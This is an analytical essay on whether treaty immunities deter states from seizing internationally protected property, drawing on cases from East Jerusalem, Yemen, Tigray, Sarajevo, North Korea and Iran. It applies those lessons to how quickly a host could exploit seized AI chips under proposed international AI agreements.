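On 25 August 2026 Israeli forces seized another UNRWA site, the Kalandia Training Centre. Unlike the headquarters, the centre was still in use. The Secretary-General's spokesman said UNRWA staff were present when the forces arrived (Arab News, *UN chief blasts ‘unlawful’ Israeli entry into UNRWA’s Kalandia center*, 2026). Alakbarov (2026), in *Statement by the United Nations Special Coordinator*, said the seizure would immediately deprive 340 young refugees of their training.

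### Had the sites lost their protection?

After the January demolition, Israel's foreign ministry said that the compound had no special legal protection and that the seizure and demolition complied with Israeli and international law. Israel did not claim a general right to take UN property. Israeli authorities also said that UNRWA owed 11 million shekels in municipal property tax and that the city had acted only after repeated warnings, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Israel Demolishes UNRWA Buildings in East Jerusalem, Sparking International Law Dispute*.

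The tax claim is the weaker argument. Guterres replied that the UN is exempt from such taxes. Even if UNRWA had owed the money, the 1946 Convention would have barred the city, like any other creditor, from taking computers to collect it.

Israel's broader case rests on consent and abuse. It had ended the 1967 agreement, and it argued in its written statement to the ICJ that nobody could trust UNRWA to keep to its humanitarian purpose. The complaint had some basis. Nichols reports that the UN dismissed nine UNRWA employees who may have been involved in the attacks of 7 October. Jerusalem Story reports that in June 2026 the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development found that 101 current and former UN staff had taken part in the attacks or had ties to Hamas's military wing.

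The UN answered that it is protected regardless of the 1967 agreement or the conduct of individual employees. The United Nations (2025) called UNRWA "an integral part of the United Nations", so the 1946 Convention covers UNRWA's property whatever the Knesset decides. Guterres added that no allegation against the UN could justify the seizure.

The UN has the stronger legal argument, though the ICJ left more of it open than it might have. An article on Völkerrechtsblog criticizes the Court for avoiding the question of whether a host can ever revoke immunities because of abuse, and for saying only that Israel had to go through the UN's own investigations first. It argues that a host may at most withdraw protection from the individuals involved, and only if a special agreement allows it. That seems right, because if a few employees' crimes ended a whole agency's immunity, a host that wanted a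 stockpile would only need to accuse some of the guards.

UNRWA's headquarters had stood empty since January 2025 because Israel had ordered the agency to leave. Israel could also argue that a building counts as UN premises because of how the UN uses it, and that this one no longer qualified, but then any host could end the protection by driving out the staff. The argument could not apply to the Kalandia training centre, where classes were still running. Israeli officials said that the Jewish National Fund, an organisation that buys and manages land for Jewish settlement, had owned the Kalandia site since 1937, according to Wiredesk's *Israeli forces seize UNRWA training centre in occupied East Jerusalem* (2026), citing Al Jazeera, but Jerusalem Story says that Jordan provided the land and that the centre opened in 1953. Ownership would matter for who eventually keeps the land, but officials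 may not enter a UN building merely because someone else owns it.

A government that wants a protected site can thus nearly always find an argument for taking it. Israel used several at once, about tax, title, consent and terrorism, and did not have to persuade anyone outside its own government before acting.

### Why the law did not hold in Jerusalem

The American and Israeli cases differ most obviously in what the legislature did. Congress passed a vague act and left it unchanged after a judge read it narrowly, while the Knesset named UNRWA in the titles of its laws and then strengthened them. A judge would therefore have had much less room to interpret the Israeli laws as consistent with the 1946 Convention.

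Ten Palestinian residents and two rights groups went to Israel's High Court to challenge the laws restricting UNRWA, but UNRWA did not join them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court to hear challenge to laws restricting UNRWA operations*. They argued mainly that the restrictions violated the rights of people who depend on the agency. The court questioned the factual basis of their petition, the paper reported in *High Court questions claims of petition against UNRWA restrictions*. UNRWA probably stayed out because the UN does not accept that Israeli courts have authority over its property, especially in occupied territory. That position is consistent, but it leaves an international body with nobody to assert its immunity in the host's courts.

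Guterres's warning has not led to a case either. The Secretary-General cannot ask the ICJ for an opinion, so the General Assembly or another authorised UN body would have to ask. Ardi Imseis, a law professor and former UNRWA legal counsel, told Jerusalem Story that an opinion under the 1946 Convention would bind Israel, unlike the Court's 2025 opinion, and would probably find Israel's actions unlawful. Eleven months after the letter, nobody had reported such a request. On 7 December 2026 the Assembly instead adopted a resolution that deplored the demolition and the seizures and called for reparations. It passed by 148 votes to 11, with 20 abstentions, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly reaffirms support for UNRWA and warns against dismantling agency* (2026).

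That vote is a fair measure of how isolated Israel was on the question, but the isolation did Israel little harm. The United States voted against the resolution, and it can veto any penalty in the Security Council. The chance of punishment in the seizure inequality was therefore close to zero. Israel also had little goodwill left to lose at the UN.

It is harder to say what Israel gained. The state had little need for the second-hand office furniture it removed with forklifts. The government wanted UNRWA out of Jerusalem, and it wanted the land. Wiredesk reports that Itamar Ben-Gvir, the national security minister, took part in the Kalandia operation and declared that the agency had no place in Jerusalem or Israel. Breaking the immunity openly was part of the benefit, because with each seizure the government also claimed sovereignty over East Jerusalem.

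The UNRWA case is a poor model for a stockpile in one respect, because the agency's immunity failed in a dispute over whether it should be there at all, whereas Kazakhstan invited the IAEA. But the case is still a useful warning. An agreement that both sides valued in 1967 gave very little protection by 2024, and the next host of an international stockpile may also change its mind over half a century.

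### Yemen: offices, vehicles and people

The Houthis, an armed movement backed by Iran, have controlled Yemen's capital, Sanaa, since 2014. They run the ministries, police and courts there, but the UN and nearly all states recognise a rival government based in Aden. Because the Houthis are not the host government, property they take is not seized in the strict sense used here. In practice, though, they are the only authority that anyone with a warehouse in Sanaa has to deal with.

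The Houthis carried out their first large wave of arrests of UN staff in June 2024. That August they took over the UN Human Rights Office in Sanaa and seized its documents, furniture and vehicles. In August 2025, after an Israeli air strike killed their prime minister, they raided premises of the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency. In October 2025 they entered the main UN compound and took phones, servers and computers. In January 2026 they entered at least six more UN offices, which were unstaffed, and took several vehicles and most of the telecommunications equipment.

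The UN counted 73 of its staff in Houthi detention by June 2026, according to Khabar Agency's *UN Reports 73 Staff Detained by Houthis, Demands Immediate Release* (2026). On 23 August the Houthi authorities sent at least six detainees to a special prosecutor in Sanaa, including a UN employee, a UN consultant and three people who had worked for non-governmental organisations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Houthis Prosecute UN, Civil Society Staff in Yemen* (2026). Mohammad El Shami of the UN Human Rights Office died after more than two years in custody. His family had received no explanation when The National's *UN outrage as staff member dies in Houthi custody* (2026) reported his death on 1 November. Yemen's recognised prime minister said more than 70 UN staff were still detained, according to Euronews' *UN demands investigation after death of staff member held by Houthis* (2026).

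In September 2026 the Houthis also took a shared UN compound in Mokha, a port on the Red Sea, during heavy fighting. All the staff had already left. Xinhua's *UN voices concern over seizure of aid facility in Yemen's Mokha* (2026) quotes a UN spokesman as saying that some of the facilities, including some fuel, appeared to be out of the UN's control. This was closer to capture in war than to the raids in Sanaa, where the Houthis had been in charge for a decade.

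The six detainees sent to the prosecutor allow another rough comparison, between UN staff, who have immunity for their official work, and charity employees, who generally do not. The Houthis sent both to the same prosecutor, so UN status made no visible difference. Nationality apparently did. Foreign UN staff caught up in the October 2025 raid were able to leave within days, while the long-term detainees are Yemenis, even though foreign and Yemeni staff have the same immunity for official acts on paper. The Houthis may have worried more about what foreign governments would do for their own citizens than about the UN's legal rights.

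Yet the Houthis did not take everything they could have in 2014. UN agencies worked in Sanaa for years, despite considerable interference, because their food and medicine kept people alive in areas the Houthis ruled. Then aid budgets shrank, and the Houthis came to believe, or found it useful to claim, that UN staff were spying for Israel and the United States. Those changes explain the timing of the raids better than the law does, since the 1946 Convention had not changed.

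### Fuel in Mekelle

On 24 August 2022 Tigrayan forces entered a World Food Programme (WFP) compound in Mekelle, the capital of Ethiopia's Tigray region, and took twelve tankers holding 570,000 litres of fuel. Fighting between these forces and the Ethiopian government had resumed that day after a truce of about five months. The WFP needed the fuel to deliver food, and its director, David Beasley, demanded it back.

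The Tigrayan authorities replied that they had earlier lent the WFP about 600,000 litres of fuel and were only recovering the debt. If the loan was real, the WFP should have repaid it. But the authorities sent armed men to collect, while a Tigrayan trader with the same claim would have had to persuade a court to ignore the WFP's immunity.

They are not known to have returned the fuel. Food aid convoys did not reach Tigray by road again until mid-November, after the two sides had signed a peace agreement, though the fighting delayed them more than the missing tankers did.

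Of all these cases, the one in Mekelle most resembles the seizure of a stockpile. Tigray had been under blockade and fuel was extremely scarce. The Tigrayan forces could use all the fuel immediately, without foreign parts or expertise. They were also already at war, so the UN's condemnation did them little further harm. But like the Houthis, they were not the country's recognised government. Ethiopia had joined the 1946 Convention and was the party that owed the WFP protection, although its army did not control the city.

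### Which hosts and which stakes

| Case | Who acted | What they wanted | What stood in the way | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1988 | Recognised government, divided | The PLO out | A court whose order it needed | Mission stayed |
| East Jerusalem, 2025–26 | Recognised government in occupied territory | UNRWA out, and the land | UN protests and a non-binding opinion | Two sites taken |
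| Sanaa, 2024–26 | De facto government | Control over the UN's work, and its equipment | The risk of losing aid | Offices, equipment and staff taken |
| Mekelle, 2022 | Regional forces at war | Fuel to use | The WFP's staff | Fuel taken |

In every breach, the people who took the property could act without an independent judge's approval and already had bad relations with the UN or most other governments. All three places were at war or near one. No breach involved a stable government on good terms with the organisation it hosted.

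This pattern should reassure the founders of a stockpile in Switzerland, and perhaps in Kazakhstan. It does not show that an immunity would hold if such a host came under severe pressure, because none of the hosts in the table was both stable and in serious need of the property. The New York case gives some reason to trust courts, but the United States could tolerate a PLO office in Manhattan, and it might not have waited for Judge Palmieri's ruling if the building had contained something the Pentagon considered vital.

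The record therefore counts against the strong claim that legal status deters seizure. Israel broke an explicit promise after the world's highest court had restated it, and the Houthis and the Tigrayan forces largely ignored the law. The record counts almost as much against the opposite claim, that immunities never restrain governments, because the mission in New York stayed open despite an act of Congress. The Jerusalem case closely fits what the planners of 1946 expected of law. The immunity made the breach plain to 148 governments, but no action followed that could have reversed it.

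### Counting the seizures that never happened

These cases make immunities look less effective than they are, because newspapers rarely report that a government respected them. A fair test also has to include the offices that police left alone, such as the UN's in Nairobi and Bangkok.

UN country teams work in 162 countries and territories. If they average twenty UN premises each, including field offices, clinics and warehouses, the total is about 3,200. This is a guess, and probably a low one, since UNRWA alone runs hundreds of schools. Between August 2024 and the end of 2026, authorities in Yemen and East Jerusalem took or forcibly closed roughly twenty premises, counting the six schools and two clinics that Israel shut, or about nine a year. Doubling that to allow for other countries and for incidents the UN did not publicize gives about twenty a year, or 0.6% of the total.

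On this estimate, host governments take or close less than 1% of UN premises a year. The estimate excludes buildings hit in the fighting in Gaza, which are a terrible loss but a different problem. It could be wrong by a factor of several without changing the general picture. UN agencies have a reason not to report minor thefts and searches, because they may lose access to the people they want to help if they complain.

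However, most governments have no use for a UN office, so the immunities cannot be credited with this 99%. Their effect depends on how many premises hosts would have taken if the law had allowed it, which nobody knows. The table shows how the estimate changes with that number, again assuming that hosts take twenty premises a year.

| Premises that hosts wanted | Taken | Left alone | Share of wanted premises left alone |
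|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 98% |

A host that wants the property usually takes it in the first row and almost never does in the last. Either could be true if 99% of premises are safe.

Even if the last row were correct, something other than immunity, such as the benefits of hosting, might explain the restraint. Foreign companies have no immunity from expropriation, yet governments seize almost none of their factories and shops in a given year. International organisations also tend to put their most valuable property in countries they trust not to seize it, so the treaties may look more effective than they are.

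Counting only the seizure plans that governments seriously considered could also err in the other direction and understate the treaties' effect. If Chayes and Chayes are right that habit keeps most officials from ever proposing a seizure, the treaties' main effect leaves no record, and such a count would miss it.

Better evidence could come from government archives. Minutes showing that ministers wanted an international body's property but decided on legal advice not to take it would greatly strengthen the case for legal status, especially if the advice came during a crisis. UN lawyers compiled surveys in 1967 and 1985 of how states had treated the organization's immunities, and Völkerrechtsblog draws on these. A new UN survey would be more useful here if it also recorded demands that hosts made and later dropped.

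The best test would compare protected and unprotected property of the same kind, in the same place and at the same time. The PLO's offices in Washington and New York almost provided such a comparison. Fuel would suit this test well, because governments short of diesel in a war or after an earthquake sometimes requisition it from private companies, and the WFP may have tanks in the same town. Nobody seems to have collected these cases. If governments regularly emptied the companies' tanks and left the WFP's full, that would be strong evidence that legal status protects useful property. If they spared the WFP only in mild shortages, or only where the law required a judge's approval for a requisition, the sceptics would have the better case.

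## Does swift punishment make the difference? The weapons depots around Sarajevo

One could argue that UN property was easy to take in Jerusalem, Sanaa and Mekelle because nobody was going to punish the takers. Around Sarajevo, NATO did threaten punishment. From February 1994, UN soldiers guarded several hundred tanks, guns and mortars in depots there, and any weapon removed from a depot became a target for NATO aircraft. Over the next fifteen months, Bosnian Serb forces took weapons back several times, and the responses varied enough to compare.

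The weapons in the depots were supervised, but they still belonged to the armies that had handed them over, and no host-state agreement covered them. The case is therefore a test of the threat of force and cannot show whether an immunity would have helped. An army also probably feels freer to take back its own guns than a government does to take an international body's uranium.

### The ultimatum of February 1994

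Bosnian Serb forces had besieged Sarajevo since 1992. After a mortar bomb killed 68 people in a market on 5 February 1994, NATO (1994) issued an ultimatum to both sides. Bosnian Serb forces had to move their heavy weapons at least 20 kilometres from the city centre or place them under the control of UN peacekeepers, and the Bosnian army had to place its own under UN control. From midnight GMT on 20 February, NATO could bomb any heavy weapon in the zone that the UN did not control, and the military facilities that supported it.

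The threat worked at first. According to a 1999 United Nations review, the UN commander in Bosnia was negotiating a ceasefire on similar terms and thought the Bosnian Serbs accepted it partly because they feared air strikes. The Croatian news agency Hina (1994) reported that by early August the depots held 323 weapons, 42 of them from the Bosnian army.

Nine of the ten depots held Serb weapons. The guards were mainly French and Ukrainian, with 20 to 30 soldiers at each depot by 1995. Because nearly all the depots were on Serb-held ground, Bosnian Serb forces controlled the roads the guards used for supplies and would need in order to leave. Some observers had opposed the arrangement because the guards could become hostages in a crisis.

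On 10 and 11 April 1994, NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces that were attacking Gorazde, a town in eastern Bosnia that the UN had declared a "safe area". On 14 April, Bosnian Serb forces took about 150 UN personnel hostage, most of them depot guards near Sarajevo. Two days later, the Bosnian Serbs agreed to a ceasefire and to release the hostages in return for an end to NATO's air patrols over Gorazde.

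### Five vehicles from Ilidza

At 3.50 in the morning on 5 August 1994, Bosnian Serb soldiers took a tank and four other armoured vehicles from a depot in the suburb of Ilidza. At 7.15 a UN general demanded them back and warned that the UN would use all available means. NATO aircraft struck later that day and destroyed a different Serb armoured vehicle. Soon after 7.30 that evening, Momcilo Krajisnik, who chaired the Bosnian Serb parliament, told a UN official by telephone that he regretted the incident and hoped no more strikes would be necessary. Hina reported that the last of the five vehicles was back by 3.30 the next afternoon, less than 36 hours after the theft.

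This is the best evidence that swift punishment works. The Bosnian Serbs lost only one vehicle in the strike, so it probably mattered mainly because it showed that NATO would act. However, they had also taken weapons from the depots at other times during the first year, and the UN had relied on negotiation to get those back, according to its *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Security Council Resolutions 982 (1995)* (1995). The Bosnian Serbs might have returned the five vehicles without any bombing, though perhaps more slowly.

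### The collapse of May 1995

The arrangement weakened in the spring of 1995 as a four-month ceasefire broke down. In April Bosnian Serb soldiers entered the Ilidza depot, set up mortars stored there and fired six shells. They ignored four warning shots from the Ukrainian guards. At a second depot, soldiers fired four rounds from an impounded artillery piece, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bosnia Serbs Raid U.N.-Guarded Arms Sites, Shell Sarajevo*. Two American jets flew low over the area and the fighting died down, but NATO did not bomb any targets. The UN still had the weapons in the narrow sense that they had never left the depots.

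The guards could still stop a small theft, as the Ukrainians at Ilidza did on the night of 2 May when someone tried to take two anti-aircraft guns. But on 7 May a mortar attack near the city killed ten people, and General Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Bosnia, called for an air strike. He dropped the idea after consulting his superiors, Yasushi Akashi and General Bernard Janvier, because the UN thought bombing would obstruct negotiations. *The Fruits of Terror* (Vasic 1995), an article in the Belgrade magazine Vreme, treats the decision not to bomb as the virtual end of the exclusion zone. Afterwards Serb tanks stayed inside the zone, and both sides used artillery freely.

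Bosnian Serb forces removed two weapons from a depot on 22 May and three more on 24 May. Smith gave them until noon on 25 May to return four of the weapons, three cannons and a mortar. They did not, and at 4.20 that afternoon NATO bombed two bunkers in an ammunition dump near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters. It bombed the dump's other six bunkers the next morning.

Bosnian Serb forces responded with acts far worse than the original breach. They shelled the town of Tuzla, killing about 70 civilians. They surrounded the depots and captured unarmed UN observers, chaining some of them up at likely targets as human shields. On the night of 27 May they blocked the last depot and took its 13 Russian guards hostage. By 30 May they were detaining 199 UN personnel and preventing another 224 from moving, and the UN had lost control of every depot around Sarajevo. NATO stopped bombing without announcing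 it.

### How guards weaken the threat

In the seizure inequality, guards inside the taker's territory reduce *p*, the chance of punishment, because whoever orders the punishment has to consider what will happen to the guards. In May 1995 the four missing weapons, three cannons and a mortar, were about 1% of the number the depots had held the previous summer. Bosnian Serb forces were holding or could trap 423 UN personnel, though not all of them were depot guards. Few governments would risk that many people over four weapons. Someone who takes a stock a few pieces at a time may therefore never take enough at once to make punishment seem worthwhile.

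The UN considered withdrawing the guards before bombing but decided that this made no sense. Nobody would have been at the depots to see whether the four weapons came back, and the hundreds still in storage would have been unguarded. The arrangement could not work without the guards, even though their presence was the main reason not to enforce it.

A guard of twenty or thirty soldiers can turn away a small party that wants two guns, but it cannot hold out against an army, and capturing the soldiers can change the other side's plans. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, told the Security Council that the UN could not get the guards out in a crisis without the consent of the party that owned the weapons. He thought full enforcement would require very large numbers of ground troops because the zone covered more than 1,200 square kilometres.

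By then the Bosnian Serbs had experience of taking UN hostages. They had taken some in April 1994, and after air strikes elsewhere that November they detained more than 400 UN personnel, releasing the last of them only on 13 December. Boutros-Ghali wrote that they had quickly learned that they could impose "an unacceptably high price" on the UN for using air power. Vasic points out that before May 1995 nobody had made a significant political concession to free UN captives. That seems nearly right, though the end of the patrols over Gorazde was a small concession. But the Bosnian Serbs gained a good deal from the UN's caution alone. On 27 May 1995 the UN's commander in Sarajevo asked for air strikes to protect French depot guards, but he too gave up the request after consulting Janvier.

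### What else had changed since August

The guards' vulnerability to hostage-taking cannot be the whole explanation, because they were just as vulnerable in August 1994. Bosnian Serb forces had taken many of them hostage only four months earlier, yet after the strike at Ilidza they returned the vehicles instead of taking hostages again.

| | August 1994 | April 1995 | May 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
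| What Bosnian Serb forces did | Took five vehicles | Fired weapons inside two depots | Took five weapons and fired others inside depots |
| Response | Air strike on one vehicle | Warning shots and low-flying jets | Air strikes on eight ammunition bunkers |
| Time until NATO bombed | Under 16 hours | Did not bomb | About three days |
| The war around Sarajevo | Mostly sniping | Ceasefire breaking down | Heavy fighting, ceasefire expired |
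| Result | All returned the next day | No penalty | UN lost all the depots |

The response was slower in May, which fits the idea that speed matters. It also followed the refusals of April and early May, which gave the Bosnian Serbs some reason to doubt the ultimatum. The May strikes were much heavier than the August strike but had a much worse result, so severity did not make up for the delay.

The war had changed as well. Vasic attributes the anxiety in Pale to the Bosnian army's repeated successes, and notes that the bombing of the dump hurt more than the UN expected because Bosnian Serb forces were short of some kinds of ammunition. The weapons had become more valuable (a higher *V* in the inequality), and the bombing gave Pale a stronger reason to stop further strikes by any means available. In August 1994, by contrast, the Bosnian Serbs were unusually isolated, which made it a bad time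 to start a fight with NATO over five vehicles. Serbia, their main supporter, had closed its border with them the day before the theft at Ilidza because they had rejected a peace plan.

There are too few episodes to separate these causes. I suspect that the state of the war mattered most and that the hostages turned a failed ultimatum into a complete collapse.

Supporters of force interpret these events differently. At a conference covered in a US Holocaust Memorial Museum report (2015), Joris Voorhoeve, who was Dutch defence minister in 1995, argued that fear of bombing could have kept Bosnian Serb forces from attacking the safe areas, but that nobody made consistent use of that threat until August 1995. Participants also blamed the "dual key", which required both the UN and NATO to approve a strike. Documents from the National Security Archive show that Smith had argued for more aggressive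 action to break the cycle in which the UN escalated, had personnel taken hostage and retreated.

Later events give them some support. The Bosnian Serbs released the last hostages in June, and by late August the UN had moved most of its exposed personnel out of their reach. On 30 August NATO began a campaign in which it dropped about 1,000 bombs. On 14 September the Bosnian Serbs agreed to withdraw their heavy weapons from around Sarajevo. They were also losing a lot of territory to Croatian and Bosnian government forces, so the bombing was not the only pressure on them. Still, NATO could now keep bombing after the Bosnian Serbs first retaliated, which it had been unable to do in May.

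That is a hard standard to meet for anyone planning to protect a stockpile with threats. Even against a much weaker opponent, NATO needed an air campaign, which began three months after the UN lost the depots.

### North Korea breaks the seals

An international body might try using seals and cameras instead of guards, who can be taken hostage. The IAEA did so at Yongbyon in North Korea, where a few inspectors monitored about 8,000 used fuel rods. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea had stopped producing plutonium in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The rods and the plants at Yongbyon belonged to North Korea, just as the guns around Sarajevo belonged to the armies there.

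The agreement broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret and oil deliveries stopped. On 21 December North Korea began breaking the seals and disabling the cameras. It expelled the inspectors by the end of the month and announced in January that it was leaving the NPT.

The seals worked very well as an alarm. The IAEA knew almost at once, and there was no innocent explanation. The planners of 1946 had wanted this kind of unmistakable warning. In February 2003 the agency's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which imposed no penalty. The rods contained roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for at least three bombs by the IAEA's measure. North Korea said later that year that it had separated the plutonium, and it tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. The breakout succeeded even though other governments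 had nearly four years to act between the warning and the test.

The response was weak partly because the United States was preparing to invade Iraq and China opposed sanctions. But as at Sarajevo, the danger to people within the taker's reach also discouraged punishment, even though no guards were at risk. North Korean artillery can reach Seoul, a city of about ten million people, so anyone considering an attack on Yongbyon had to weigh the risk to Seoul's residents. Keeping international staff out of danger therefore removes this obstacle only if the taker has nobody else to threaten.

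### Iran's uranium after the bombing

In Iran, the use of force came before inspectors lost access. Until June 2025, IAEA inspectors could check Iran's own stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which was under the agency's safeguards. On 12 June the agency's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in.

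The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating and ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on a way to resume cooperation, but Iran's foreign minister warned that Iran would consider the agreement ended if UN sanctions returned, according to Michigan Public's *Iran and nuclear watchdog sign agreement seeking path to restart cooperation* (2025). The sanctions returned later that month. Iran was using access much as the Bosnian Serbs had used the guards. Other governments wanted access, and Iran could withhold it whenever they punished Iran.

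In June 2026 Iran and the United States signed a 14-point memorandum, and Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, expected inspections to go ahead, but they did not do so at the bombed sites. On 9 September the Board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto any penalty, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considered Council action unlikely.

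The IAEA's figure of 440.9 kilograms of enriched uranium is therefore an estimate for 13 June 2025. By the agency's measure, that is enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA said in September 2026 that it could not establish the stock's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Grossi had said in March that the agency believed a significant share was in tunnels at Isfahan. The new enrichment plant may be there too, but the agency told its members in November that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

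The latest Board meeting did not change this. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle prevented inspections, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. In the previous quarter, the IAEA had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, had argued in September that the strikes had made safe access to the damaged sites impossible. In November he said that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV.

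Najafi is right that the bombing prevented the visit to Isfahan and came before the law that ended cooperation. But the bombing does not explain why Iran has gone seventeen months without even saying where the uranium is, which it could do without letting anyone into a damaged tunnel. Iran may fear that this information would serve as a list of targets. Kazakhstan's offer to store the uranium is still pending while inspectors cannot verify the stock.

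The bombing probably made the uranium harder for Iran to use, since Iran would need working centrifuges to enrich it to weapons grade. That lowers *s* in the inequality and may have gained a good deal of time. But the bombing also left the location of the material uncertain, which makes any further threat less useful. NATO could see the ammunition dump at Pale, whereas a government that wanted to destroy or recover Iran's uranium would first have to find it. If the plant at Isfahan survived, Iran may also have somewhere to enrich the uranium.

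## Would a host gain more from AI hardware than from uranium?

Iran's uranium still has to go through working centrifuges before anyone can build a bomb with it, whereas a data centre full of AI chips is ready to use on the day a government takes it. People who trust legal status assume that the host has only a modest amount to gain, and the planners of 1946 assumed that it would need a year or more to use what it took. If chips are both more valuable and quicker to use, both arguments are weaker and the sceptics' case is stronger.

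### Who would own the chips

The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would leave large data centres in private hands and might require small clusters to move into bigger buildings. The clusters' owners could still use them remotely, according to notes on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by two of the institute's researchers.

A host could seize a data centre without breaking this draft treaty if it nationalised the company, let the inspectors stay and ran only permitted work. The draft requires 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of chips, but "transfer" seems to mean moving them, not changing their owner. The host would be in breach once it shut out the inspectors or started a banned training run.

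Scher and colleagues want other states to respond quickly to a breach. A government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, can order a violator to give up AI hardware, but only by consensus, so neither country would ever receive such an order. As a last resort, any member state may sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware if it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The Council reviews the attack afterwards but cannot veto it in advance. This deals with Baruch's worry about the veto, though attacking a nuclear power would be no less dangerous.

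To leave the treaty, a state must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, send its large clusters abroad or permanently disable them. A host that wanted to keep the chips would therefore have no reason to leave lawfully.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice. He worries that a country outside the agreement might start building a large data centre, and the fastest so far took about four months to build. A host that seizes a finished data centre skips the construction. Finke also assumes that states cannot switch off one another's chips, in which case a state's main reason to comply would be to protect its reputation.

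The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a plan published in July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would keep developing AI slowly. The hardware would presumably stay with those companies. The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The blogger Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments would place or design large data centres so that others could disable or destroy the chips before anyone who abandoned the deal gained a decisive lead. This would protect the agreement by making the chips worthless to whoever took them.

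Other plans would put the hardware under international control. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. If the consortium bought its own chips, they would be an internationally owned stockpile, and immunities like the uranium bank's could cover them. The chips would also be an unusually tempting target, since no other lawful project would be developing AI that advanced.

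Scher and colleagues also mention putting important hardware in third countries that could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the treaty. The safeguard would then be the host's power to seize the chips, which a ban on confiscation like the one in the Kazakh agreement would remove. The drafters would have to decide whether they were more worried about the host or the owner.

### What a host could make from the uranium

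An enrichment plant splits uranium into a product with more of the isotope U-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. The total amount of U-235 stays the same, so

**product = feed × (xf − xt) / (xp − xt)**

where xf, xp and xt are the percentages of U-235 in the feed, the product and the tails. The bank's sixty cylinders hold about 92 tonnes of uranium when full, enriched to at most 4.95%. If a plant turned all of it into 90% enriched uranium and left 0.3% in the tails, it would produce 92 × (4.95 − 0.3) / (90 − 0.3), or about 4.8 tonnes. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, so this would be enough for about 170.

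Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant. Converting the whole bank to weapons-grade uranium would take about 267,000 separative work units, the measure of enrichment effort. A host with a small plant that could supply 5,000 units a year would need more than fifty years, though it could have enough for a first bomb in about four months, or sooner if it wasted more uranium.

The uranium stock is reactor fuel to a host that cannot enrich it. It cost less than the $150 million donors gave for the bank, although prices have risen since. By comparison, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

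### Seven hours of computing

Suppose a host takes a data centre with 100,000 H100s. In theory, each chip can do 989 trillion operations a second at a precision commonly used for training. In practice, a large training run might achieve 40% of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together the chips would do 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach 10²⁴, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

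The notes on If Anyone Builds It use more optimistic assumptions (lower precision and 50% utilisation), which would cut the time to under three hours. On the same assumptions, 16 chips, the most anyone could keep without monitoring, would take two years.

Passing the limit would not by itself give the host a dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already used about three times that much computing. By 2025 about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ operations, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. To get ahead of those models, the host would have to run the chips for longer.

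| Operations | What the number represents | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Draft limit for further training of existing models | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Draft limit for new models | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | Level that about 30 models had passed by 2025 | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ | 100 times the limit for new models | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 1,000 times the limit for new models | 9½ months |

These times are far shorter than any legal procedure. The tribunal in the Kazakh agreement might take fifteen months to assemble, by which time the chips could have done 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations. Even in the five days that Scher and colleagues allow for answering a complaint, the host could do 17 times as much computing as the limit permits. It would need to have its data and code ready, but it could prepare them in secret before touching the data centre.

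How much the host gained would depend on what everyone else was doing with their chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 100,000 is about 0.5% of the total. In an open race, that share would give a country little advantage. But a treaty that restricted all the other chips to running older models under inspection would make these more valuable to steal, because a host that used even 0.5% of the world's chips freely might take the lead.

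The other countries could respond by using their own chips again, the kind of response the planners of 1946 expected. They would have about 200 times as many chips as the host and would probably overtake it, but only by restarting the race that the treaty was meant to stop. MIRI accepts that this could happen if the other countries were not sure they could stop the host another way.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two rivals, estimates how much time the other side would have to respond. In its main example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused, but only 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader. The agreement holds only if the other side has at least 6.9 months to respond, because with less time, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to the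 two countries.

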